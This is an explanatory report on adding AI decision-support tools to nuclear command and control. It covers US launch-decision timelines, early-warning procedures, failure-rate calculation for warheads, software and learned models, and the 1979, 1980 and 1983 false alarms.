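# AI decision support and nuclear command: calculable systems, entanglement, and whether it can be avoided

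## How nuclear warning and launch decisions work

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, from monitoring and planning to the order to use them or hold them back. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a Federation of American Scientists assessment of the American system, describes early machines that tracked aircraft from radar data and filtered cluttered radar returns for signs of missiles. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the intelligence, surveillance and planning systems that surround nuclear command. Some of these programs are decision-support tools, which sort data, rank threats or draft options while a person keeps the formal decision. How much good or harm such a tool can do depends on where its output enters the process and how long people have to check it.

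The American process is the best documented, though most of its operational detail is secret. US doctrine separates two terms that writers often confuse. NC2 (nuclear command and control) is authority over nuclear weapons and the exercise of that authority. NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) is the system of people, procedures, sensors, computers and communications links used to exercise it. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that American NC3 consists of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

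*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), a guide by a retired US Air Force general, lists the five functions that doctrine assigns to NC2. Force management covers assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces. Planning means writing and revising the plans for their use. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and events around the world. Decision-making is the review and consultation that precede a choice. Force direction means carrying out that choice, including any orders to fire, stop or disable weapons. Under this scheme, a program that ranks threats belongs to situation monitoring, and one that drafts strike options belongs to planning.

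Hays describes the standard for the whole system as the "always/never rule," which requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. These two requirements are hardest to meet together when time is short.

### From launch to order

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives an unofficial minute-by-minute estimate of what would happen if Russia launched missiles at the United States.

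| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect hot exhaust and send the data to warning teams |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence in a threat to North America: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
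| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; teams confirm the attack and update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon war room transmits it |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the weapons |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
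| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

Early warning is the detection and assessment of a possible missile attack by satellites, radars and their operators. A rare official source on how it works is an instruction that Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and released with redactions in 2018. Newer rules may have replaced it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) shows that the instruction splits the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out from the launch's location and heading whether it threatens American interests. Notification means passing the result to command centres.

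Operators can adjust how readily the system reports, but the drafters conceded that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". The setting depends on the use. Commanders want the fastest possible report of short-range missiles aimed at forces in a region and accept more false reports to get it, whereas the standard for an attack on the United States is unambiguous warning. The false-alarm rate therefore depends partly on the equipment and partly on which error an organisation minds more.

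The main technical check on a false detection is a second, physically different sensor. An infrared satellite detects heat from a rocket engine, while a ground radar detects radio waves reflected off the object in flight. Solar glare might trigger the satellite and an electronic fault might trigger the radar, but neither is likely to produce matching tracks on both. The Pentagon calls this check dual phenomenology. According to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, a signal must pass this test before officers assess it as a viable threat. Human analysts also consider whether an attack is plausible given the international situation. This check is presumably weakest in a crisis, when an attack would be plausible.

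Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only once two independent kinds of sensor agree, but in Blair's timeline the president hears of the threat between minutes 4 and 10, before the radars confirm it between minutes 10 and 15. The most likely explanation is that satellite data can start the telephone calls, while a formal finding of attack waits for the radars. Hays allows that satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president. If that is right, the president may have only satellite data for the first minutes.

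The rule also works only where both kinds of sensor cover the area. Strategic Command's instruction grades each sensor system green when it covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area and red when it covers less than 25 per cent. The rule suits ballistic missiles, which burn hot and then coast along a predictable arc, but Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast to escape detection all the way to their targets.

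Officers assess the warning in a series of conference calls. Many of these calls end before reaching the president because the participants decide that the warning is false, as they did in 1979 after a test scenario got into the live system. If they don't dismiss the warning, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president, who alone can authorise nuclear use. Other senior officials join if they get on the line in time, and in Blair's account they only listen unless the president asks for their views. Because the president would have only minutes to decide, the options would most likely come from plans that Strategic Command had written in advance.

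To order a strike, the president reads out an identifying code. The war room turns the decision into a coded message, which Blair estimated to be half the length of a tweet. It sends the message by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Launch crews compare the message with codes they already have. Two people must act at each critical step, so that no officer can fire a weapon alone.

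### How firm the minutes are

Nobody outside the system can verify Blair's figures, though he had unusual grounds for them. Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, records that he was a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the American land-based type, from 1972 to 1974, and later wrote a highly classified analysis of nuclear command for a congressional agency. He also campaigned for tighter controls on launch authority, and public discussion relies heavily on him. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which briefs members of Congress, reports that Minuteman missiles would fire two minutes after an order and submarines in fifteen, but it quotes Blair for those numbers, so it does not independently confirm his timeline. His figures also varied. In The Japan Times (2017) he allowed the president at most ten minutes to decide, while the 2019 timeline leaves about seven.

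Those seven minutes are what is left of the incoming missiles' flight time, which is less than half an hour, after the other steps. Detection, assessment and the first briefing take about ten minutes, and sending the order, checking it and launching the missiles from their silos take another ten. Any delay in these steps, or a shorter flight, leaves the president less time to decide. Hays puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, but at only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons, and the president could then have almost no time to decide.

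Chambers and colleagues object to describing the launch decision as a countdown. They give no figure more precise than "a limited number of minutes", and they deny that the steps follow a fixed order that ends in a launch. Leaders would move back and forth between working out what had happened and weighing what to do, and a president can always decline to strike or wait for more information. This seems right for most crises, since the decision might take hours or days. It helps less with the case in Blair's table, a massive attack on the silos, where they accept that a president would have minutes to act before the missiles there were lost.

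### Launch on warning and second strike

The countdown exists because of launch on warning, the option of firing after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose Cannons* that this requires early detection, a quick presidential decision and rapid launch by the commanders of the weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, calls the same option "launch under attack", whereas Hays reserves that phrase for a launch after the first nuclear explosions on American or allied soil. Waiting until the whole attack is over is called "riding out".

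The pressure to launch quickly comes from missiles in silos. Bombers can move to other bases if they have enough warning, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find. Silos cannot move, so their missiles must be launched before an attack arrives or risk being destroyed. A state can tolerate riding out a nuclear attack if it has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate afterward. The United States relies mainly on its submarines for this capability.

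Chambers and colleagues report that successive administrations have made it policy not to rely on launch on warning. They expect real pressure to launch on warning only in a huge attack on American nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. They still want to keep the option, because an attacker who knows that the silos might be empty has less reason to strike them. Critics have long thought that the risk of a mistaken launch outweighs this benefit. The National Security Archive (2019) traces the dispute through government records and notes that the Minuteman force stayed on hair-trigger alert after the Cold War. What a president would do is unknown, and Hays describes the ambiguity as deliberate.

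### Other nuclear-armed states

No common standard governs how the nine nuclear-armed states build these systems. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, a summary of a workshop of fifty specialists, add that outsiders can make only modest claims about them. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast network that dates from the Cold War. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, write that Russia's leadership receives an automatic warning, while a duty officer reports by a separate channel and can argue that the alert is a mistake. China has a simpler and newer system and does not publish its notification procedure. India and Pakistan place authority in collective bodies and concentrate their command centres near the seat of government. Saltini and colleagues worry that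 this concentration would let one failure or strike disable much of the command system. North Korea's arrangements are largely opaque. Given these differences, the number of minutes available for an American decision does not carry over to a crisis between, say, India and Pakistan.

### Software that advises and machines that launch

"AI" covers programs that work in quite different ways. In rule-based software, people write the instructions, such as to raise an alert if a heat signal exceeds a set threshold. The same input gives the same output, and engineers can analyse the software's failures beforehand. Such a system is hard-wired in the sense that its responses are fixed in advance, even if it consists entirely of code. Hruby and Miller give aircraft autopilots and the controls of nuclear power plants as examples. Rule-based software fails in situations for which nobody wrote a rule.

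A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data. It can find patterns that no one could have written down as rules, and its results are probabilities. It may fail on cases unlike those in its training data, and even its designers often cannot explain a particular result. Large language models are learned models that train on text and produce text. An analyst might use one to summarise intelligence reports, and a planner might use one to draft options. The output would be fluent whether or not it was correct.

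How a program works does not determine what it is allowed to do. Hruby and Miller use the usual terms: a person is "in the loop" if they make the final decision, "on the loop" if they supervise a machine that acts by itself, and "out of the loop" if nobody does either. People's role can differ from one step to the next. In 2020 the general who then headed US Northern Command argued before Congress for putting people on the loop in missile detection to gain speed, which is very different from proposing to let a machine fire. Saltini and colleagues describe existing software that characterises possible threats, tracks the readiness of forces, presents options and their consequences, and composes launch messages once a person, not the software, has decided to launch.

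The usual example of a machine that comes close is Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western writers call the Dead Hand. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike had killed the leadership. Both superpowers feared such a strike, and the United States responded, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, with underground command posts, an airborne one, and a military aide who carries the launch codes close to the president. Perimeter went further towards automation, though Hruby and Miller call it only semi-automated. They report that many believe a person must still authorise the launch, but secrecy has kept this unconfirmed. Perimeter dates from the Cold War, so near-automatic retaliation evidently does not depend on learned models.

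What follows is mainly concerned with advice. A ban on automatic launch would not address this concern, because a president with sole authority would still decide based on an assessment that officers and their software had prepared. By Blair's figures, the president would have about seven minutes to question it.

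## Why nuclear organisations want failure rates they can calculate

A president with about seven minutes to question a warning cannot inspect the equipment that produced it, so confidence in that equipment has to come from work that engineers did beforehand. Engineers in the American nuclear programme have tried, where they could, to express this confidence as a number, such as one failure in a billion. Governments need such numbers because they make two competing demands of nuclear weapons.

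### Always and never

The two demands together form the always/never rule, which Hays calls the standard for the whole system. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with describing them as a dilemma. They conflict because every safeguard adds a part that can fail. For example, a switch that blocks stray electricity could fail and block the real firing signal.

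*One in a Million, Given the Accident* (Weaver, 2014) describes a dispute between the Army and Sandia National Laboratories, the American weapons laboratory where Weaver worked as an engineer. In the late 1950s, Sandia's engineers wanted to fit missile warheads with devices that would allow arming only after they sensed the conditions of flight. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. Such disputes lasted for decades, and safety changes that designers thought urgent routinely waited years for military approval and money from Congress. The political scientist Scott Sagan concluded that American commands had been "asked to do the impossible" (quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). Since engineers cannot eliminate either unintended detonations or warheads that fail when used, somebody has to decide how much of each risk to tolerate.

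Deterrence also depends on what an adversary believes. Dumbacher and Stoutland (2020), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization*, argue that it requires adversaries, among others, to have confidence in both halves of the rule. An adversary that suspected launch orders would not get through might hope to attack without retaliation. One that feared a mistaken launch would have a reason to keep its own forces ready to fire. Because of secrecy, an adversary cannot check the calculations and has to judge from missile tests, exercises and visible forces. A calculated failure rate therefore presumably does more to reassure the weapons' owners than their adversaries.

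### Who wants calculable equipment

The best evidence that nuclear organisations want failure rates they can calculate concerns warheads. A Department of Defense manual on nuclear weapon safety requires "quantifiable design criteria" for premature detonation, and engineers at Sandia have written openly about how they try to meet them.

The evidence is thinner for warning and communications. Hruby and Miller cite a forecast by three outside scholars, Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, that AI in nuclear systems would be rule-based because the consequences of failure would be so severe. Mallory Stewart, a former US assistant secretary of state for arms control, is closer to an insider. In an interview for Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, she said she found nuclear risk easier to grasp than AI risk because the "underlying capacity" of a nuclear system does not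 evolve. None of these people reports an official rule against software without a known failure rate, so the claim that nuclear organisations distrust learned models for this reason is an inference from how they treat warheads.

Some people inside the armed forces disagree with this preference. In the master's thesis *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, Falcone (2019), a US Navy lieutenant, objected that rule-based programs can handle only what their designers imagined. He thought that learned models could pick out false detections in sensor data and give commanders more time, and he worried that early misuse would stigmatise the technology. Procurement has not strictly favoured old methods either. Dumbacher and Stoutland examined 46 American programmes connected with nuclear modernisation and found that 41 were adding new or upgraded digital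 components. Nearly a quarter involved automation or machine learning, though the combined figure does not show how many used learned models.

The best-known evidence for this preference is the floppy disks in the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries emergency messages from command centres to nuclear forces. GAO's *Information Technology* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the system ran on a 1970s IBM computer and used 8-inch disks. FedTech (2016) reported that the Pentagon defended the old technology on the grounds that it isolated the system. A Pentagon spokeswoman told The Two-Way, a news blog run by the American broadcaster NPR, that the system remained in use because "it still works". The blog post, carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2016), also quoted the auditors' finding that spare parts were hard to find.

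The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in June 2019. Insinna interviewed Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron maintained the system, for *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* (2019). Rossi said that "it's the age that provides that security", since nobody can hack a machine that has no internet address. But his programmers were constantly rewriting the software, including the parts that missile crews use, so the system kept changing despite its age and isolation. Neither Rossi nor the spokeswoman claimed to know how often it would fail.

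### Four properties and one definition

People who argue about nuclear computers often treat four separate properties as one. A system is deterministic if the same input, given the same stored data, always produces the same output. It is simple if it has few parts that interact in few ways. It is isolated if it is not connected to outside networks. It has a known failure rate if testing or analysis supports a probability of failure per hour, per use or per lifetime, under stated conditions.

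These properties can occur separately. Radioactive decay is random, yet physicists know its rate very precisely, so a known rate does not require determinism. A deterministic program can contain a mistake and give the same wrong answer every time. Isolation protects a computer from remote attack but does not correct errors already inside it. Simplicity helps mainly because it makes the analysis possible. Johnson and Butler, two NASA engineers, explain in their paper *Design for Validation* that reliability analysis is manageable only when few interacting components need modelling and their failures combine in simple ways.

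A hard-wired system, as defined earlier, must be deterministic, and engineers must be able to analyse its failures beforehand. This is a weaker requirement than a known failure rate, because engineers may understand how a system can fail without knowing how often it will.

| System | Deterministic? | Simple? | Known failure rate? | Hard-wired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay circuit | Yes, while its parts work | Yes, if small | Yes, from repeated tests of its parts | Yes |
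| Rule-based radar program | Yes, if data and timing are the same | Often not | Seldom, if the required rate is very low | Yes, if engineers can trace its rules |
| Frozen neural network | Yes, apart from small rounding differences | No | Only for conditions like those of its tests | No |
| Language model | Usually not | No | Only for conditions like those of its tests | No |

The table leaves out isolation because engineers could keep any of the four off a network.

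A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens or closes. Engineers can run thousands of identical relays until they wear out, count the failures, and draw every path through a small circuit. A radar program may contain far too many paths to draw, but an engineer can still trace the instructions that led it to raise an alert.

A frozen neural network shows the difference between the properties most clearly. A neural network is a learned model that passes data through layers of simple calculations, and training sets the numbers, or parameters, in those calculations. Once engineers freeze the parameters, the network is deterministic, so the same radar image will produce essentially the same answer each time. But nobody can tell from the parameters which unfamiliar images it will get wrong. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), explains that all of a trained model's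 knowledge is in these numbers, and that people generally cannot translate them into rules they understand. The network therefore fails the second condition for a hard-wired system.

A language model usually fails the first one too. It calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Engineers can make it choose the most probable word every time, which makes its answers, including its mistakes, nearly repeatable.

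### How engineers combine failure probabilities

Engineers usually count the failures of a system's parts and use them to calculate how often the whole system will fail. Parts are in series if all of them must work. A message that has to pass through three links, each of which works 99 per cent of the time, arrives with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97 per cent. Parts are in parallel if one working part is enough. Sending a launch order by several routes at once puts the routes in parallel, which makes the order more likely to arrive. If each of three separate routes fails 1 per cent of the time, the order fails to arrive only when all three fail, with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

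The same arithmetic shows why "always" and "never" conflict. Suppose a satellite and a radar each miss 2 in 100 real attacks, and each wrongly reports an attack on 1 in 1,000 occasions when there is none. These figures are invented, but any others would show the same pattern.

| Rule for raising an alert | Chance of a false alert | Chance of missing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 100 |
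| Both sensors must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 4 in 100 |
| Either sensor is enough | About 2 in 1,000 | 4 in 10,000 |

Requiring two sensors to agree makes false alerts a thousand times rarer than with one sensor, but roughly doubles missed attacks. Accepting an alert from either sensor makes missed attacks rarer, but roughly doubles false alerts.

Multiplying probabilities in this way is valid only if the failures are independent. They are not independent when a single fault can defeat several safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose that two barriers each fail once in 1,000 accidents. If their failures are independent, both will fail in one accident in a million. But if 1 per cent of each barrier's failures come from something that defeats both, such as a fire, both will fail in about 11 accidents in a million.

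Weaver describes a near-disaster of this kind. In January 1961 a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of them. A single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. An analyst who had multiplied the four failure probabilities as if they were independent would have badly underestimated the danger.

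### The warhead criteria of 1968

By the late 1960s American agencies were calculating warhead safety in incompatible ways. Weaver reports that some assumed an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure such as "one in a million" applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, or to one year or a weapon's lifetime.

Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, a senior body overseeing the weapons programme, settled the matter in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission on 14 March 1968. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes it. The letter set two limits on the probability that malfunctioning components would cause a premature nuclear detonation:

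- one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per warhead over its lifetime, in normal storage and operation;
- one in a million (10⁻⁶) per warhead for each accident or exposure to abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a lightning strike.

Both limits apply before the warhead receives the signal that must precede arming. For a stockpile of 10,000 warheads, the first limit allows a total probability of about one in 100,000 over the warheads' lifetimes. Weaver adds a third requirement. If the conventional explosive in a warhead goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the probability of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million.

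These criteria are unusually exact, but they cover only malfunctions in the warhead. A weapon could meet all of them and still explode because a president ordered its launch in response to a false warning.

The limits did not specify how engineers should meet them. A new safety group at Sandia concluded that existing methods could not estimate such probabilities, because too few weapons had been in accidents and the range of possible accidents was too wide. Its engineers then burned and damaged components to see what would happen. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and switches closed when they should have stayed open. The group displayed the results to managers and visiting officials in what it called the "burned board room".

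The design approach that followed uses several barriers whose failures are meant to be independent. Some are strong switches that respond only to a complex signal unlikely to occur by accident. Another protection is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, deliberately made weak so that it fails early in a fire. Wolfgang compares the two to a steel lock and an ice-cream bar, since it matters only that the ice cream melts first. If failures are independent, two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 times will both fail once in a million times, and three will all fail once in a billion.

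Engineers multiply in this way because they cannot test the final figure directly. Wolfgang writes that a one-in-a-million device is "almost impossible to verify", since a test would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the laboratories would ever make. Engineers therefore base the claim on computer models, tests of individual barriers, and a physical argument that the barriers will not fail together. Weaver acknowledges that this last argument becomes harder to sustain as a design grows more complex.

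Older weapons did not meet the new standard for a long time. According to Weaver, only half of the stockpile had the new safety design in 1990, more than twenty years after Walske's letter. *Nuclear weapon safety*, a summary of an expert panel's findings, reported that most weapons then in the stockpile would need modification or retirement, and that the data for a credible safety analysis did not exist for some of them. Nuclear organisations did want safety they could calculate, but for decades they often put cost and readiness first.

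### What a clean record can prove

Testing can put an upper limit on a failure rate even if nothing ever fails. Let *p* be the probability of failure in one trial, and assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

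(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A device that passes 3,000 trials without failing probably fails less than once in 1,000 trials. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to show that.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million hours on average, engineers need about three million hours without a failure. That takes about 340 years with one system, or about three and a half years with 100 identical systems. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

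The rule also shows how little the accident record proves. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. If these are treated as 32 equal trials, the upper bound on the chance of a nuclear detonation is about 9 per cent per accident, whereas Walske's limit was one in a million. The bound should be even higher, because in several early accidents the nuclear material was not inside the weapon, so they should not count as trials. Similarly, the claim that the floppy-disk system "still works" is good evidence against frequent failure but almost no evidence against a fault that appears once in a century.

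### Why software is harder than switches

Software fails when an input exposes a mistake in its design, not because it wears out. Every copy contains the same mistake, so engineers cannot estimate the failure rate just by counting broken parts.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli applied the testing argument to life-critical software, such as that used in aircraft, and concluded that statistical methods could not establish the reliability it needs. A 1993 version put the required failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 340,000 years of testing on one computer.

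Butler and Finelli argue that software developers cannot copy the warhead designers by having separate teams write two versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates, because nobody can show that the versions fail independently. Different programmers may misunderstand the same requirement or overlook the same unusual case. Testing whether both versions fail together less than once in a billion hours would take as long as testing one program to that standard.

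Littlewood and Strigini also found, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), that developers of the most critical software did not usually demonstrate rigorously that it met its reliability requirements, which were often near or beyond the limits of the field. In a 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini recalled that demands for failure rates below 10⁻⁹ per hour had prompted the paper.

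Software reliability can still sometimes be measured. Writing from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers could quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warned that developers who merely followed a standard might miss chances to reduce risk. The number of trials is manageable for a modest target, since 30,000 realistic trials without a failure would support a failure rate of one in 10,000. The difficulty arises when software must meet the extremely low failure rates that nuclear organisations demand of warheads.

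*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard whose drafters gave no guidance on predicting reliability from a program's structure or defect history, because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. Developers of critical software therefore rely heavily on showing that they specified, wrote and reviewed it carefully, which is evidence of good work but does not provide a failure rate.

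### Why learned models are harder still

A learned model has the problems of ordinary software and several more. The first is that nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on. Falcone compares a warning model to one that learns to find cancer in medical images and becomes more reliable with experience, but hospitals have many images from patients whose diagnosis doctors later confirmed.

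The gap is more serious for some tasks than for others. Satellites observe missile tests and ordinary background heat, so engineers could measure how often a model raises a false alarm on a normal day. Hruby and Miller note that data exist on how missile launches look to sensors, and that developers can use physical models to simulate newer missiles. Developers have far fewer examples of early-warning failures. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) similarly argues that a model trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one.

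Simulation can produce as many trials as developers want. Three million simulated attacks without an error would give a bound of one in a million on the error rate, but the bound would apply only to attacks generated by that simulator. If its designers had left out some unusual feature of a real attack, more runs would not reveal the omission.

A second problem is drift, in which real inputs come to differ, gradually or suddenly, from the training data. A new satellite, a new type of missile or a change in an adversary's exercises could cause it, and a crisis could change many inputs at once. Scharre told Breaking Defense (2025) that a model might be accurate enough in peacetime that people stop checking it, then fail in a crisis unlike any in its training data. Some of today's best models solve unfamiliar problems well, so his claim that AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty" is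 too sweeping. Still, success on one kind of new problem does not show how often a model would fail on another.

A low average error rate can hide a high error rate in a crisis. Suppose that a model makes one error in a million assessments in peacetime and one in ten during a crisis, and that only one assessment in a million takes place in a crisis. Its overall error rate is about 1.1 in a million. Almost all of its record would come from peacetime, so a president in a crisis could infer very little from that rate about whether the current assessment was right.

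Retraining the model on newer data can counter drift, but it creates a third problem. Retraining can change parameters throughout the network, so the old model's clean record does not carry over to the new one and *n* returns to zero. Changes to ordinary software also weaken earlier test results, but engineers can often trace which functions a change affects. With a neural network, they can repeat all the old tests to check that the new version still handles those cases, though its other behaviour remains uncertain. An organisation must therefore choose between a frozen model that grows out of date and an updated one with a short record.

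Proposals for managing these problems mostly limit where people use the models and set rules for checking them. In 2021 Hruby and Miller judged that methods for testing military AI were at a very early stage. They wanted developers to test models against deliberate deception before deployment and to keep checking them afterwards. Dumbacher and Stoutland wanted every digital system to meet set reliability and security thresholds before it joined the nuclear enterprise. Continuous checking might catch slow drift, but could come too late in a crisis lasting minutes.

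In his 2025 proposal, Lin starts with the task. He considers a use less risky if the stakes are low, people have time to review the output, evaluators have a clear standard for judging it, and operators can isolate the model if it fails. Predictive maintenance, in which a model estimates when a part will need replacing, meets most of these conditions because mechanics can inspect the part to check whether the model was right. A model that judges whether an attack has begun meets few of them. The stakes are extremely high, there is little time for review, and the correct answer may become clear only after the decision.

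Engineers could also surround a learned model with hard-wired limits, as they surround a warhead's firing circuit with barriers. This works best when they can state in advance which outputs are unacceptable. A simple program can block a command to unlock a weapon, but it cannot easily detect that a plausible summary omits the most important report.

Falcone's argument still has some force. To be useful, a tool that advises people has to improve the combined judgement of people and machines, but it need not meet a warhead's standard of one in a billion. It should be compared with the officers and software that assess warnings now, and Strategic Command acknowledges in its own instruction that no setting can eliminate their false reports.

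## What past false alarms show about hard-wired systems

To make Falcone's comparison, we need to know roughly how well officers and their software have assessed warnings so far. The best public evidence comes from the Cold War. The United States has declassified files on false alarms in 1979 and 1980 at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that assessed missile warnings from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The evidence on the best-known Soviet alarm, in 1983, is thinner and comes mainly from the recollections of the officer on duty and later work by outside scientists. In all these cases the computers followed rules that people had written.

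### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing software on the same computers that processed real warnings. The test included a simulated Soviet attack, which somehow passed into the live display and from there to other command posts. The simulation was designed to look realistic, and the screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

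The alarm ended because some sensors also sent their data to the other command posts, bypassing NORAD's computers. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers noticed the mismatch within a minute and dismissed the threat in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts the time until NORAD's formal assessment. Brown also wrote that no nuclear forces raised their alert level, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft.

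NORAD had foreseen the danger of testing on a live system. Its officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government provided $16 million for a separate test centre.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD checked its lines to other command posts by sending them a constant stream of messages. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began turning some of the zeros into twos.

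The screen at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles and soon afterwards 200. In less than two minutes the command ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Hart and Goldwater (1980) found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report for the Senate, that officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts saw different numbers.

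Ending the alert took much longer. The duty officer in the Pentagon war room called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under the standing procedures, such a conference also triggered the launch of the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat and stayed up for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. Brown gave Carter this figure in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and it matches the clock times in a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980).

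Engineers then installed software to catch any repeat of the fault and ran the computers in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce it. The fault recurred on 6 June, but the new software missed it and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. Brown told Carter that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system".

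Nobody seems to have predicted this fault, though its general type was familiar. Congress's auditors had criticised NORAD's computers since 1978, mainly for poor management and too little capacity. In GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), they judged both the 1979 and 1980 failures preventable and blamed the 1980 failure on a lack of software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD added such checks, changed the format of its test messages, and installed a screen that let staff see what they were sending, which they previously had no way to do.

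### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker where staff checked these reports, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out a probable cause. Soviet designers knew that reflected sunlight could mimic rocket exhaust, so they chose orbits from which the satellites viewed American missile fields at a grazing angle. Reflected sunlight would then cross a long stretch of atmosphere, which would absorb much of it. Near the autumn equinox, however, these orbits allowed the sun, a missile field in Montana and the satellite to line up so that clouds acted as mirrors. If the clouds were high enough, there was little air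 above them to dim the reflection, and the satellite received a much stronger signal.

Petrov had to judge the warning within minutes. He later said he was sure the alarm was false only after 23 minutes, when no missiles had arrived.

### What Petrov knew

Petrov was unusually well placed to doubt the warning system. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining its programs, and it had entered service before it was fully ready. But he did not know that sunlight had caused the alarm. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts that he doubted the alarm mainly because he expected the United States to open a war with far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing, although at first it was too early for them to detect an attack.

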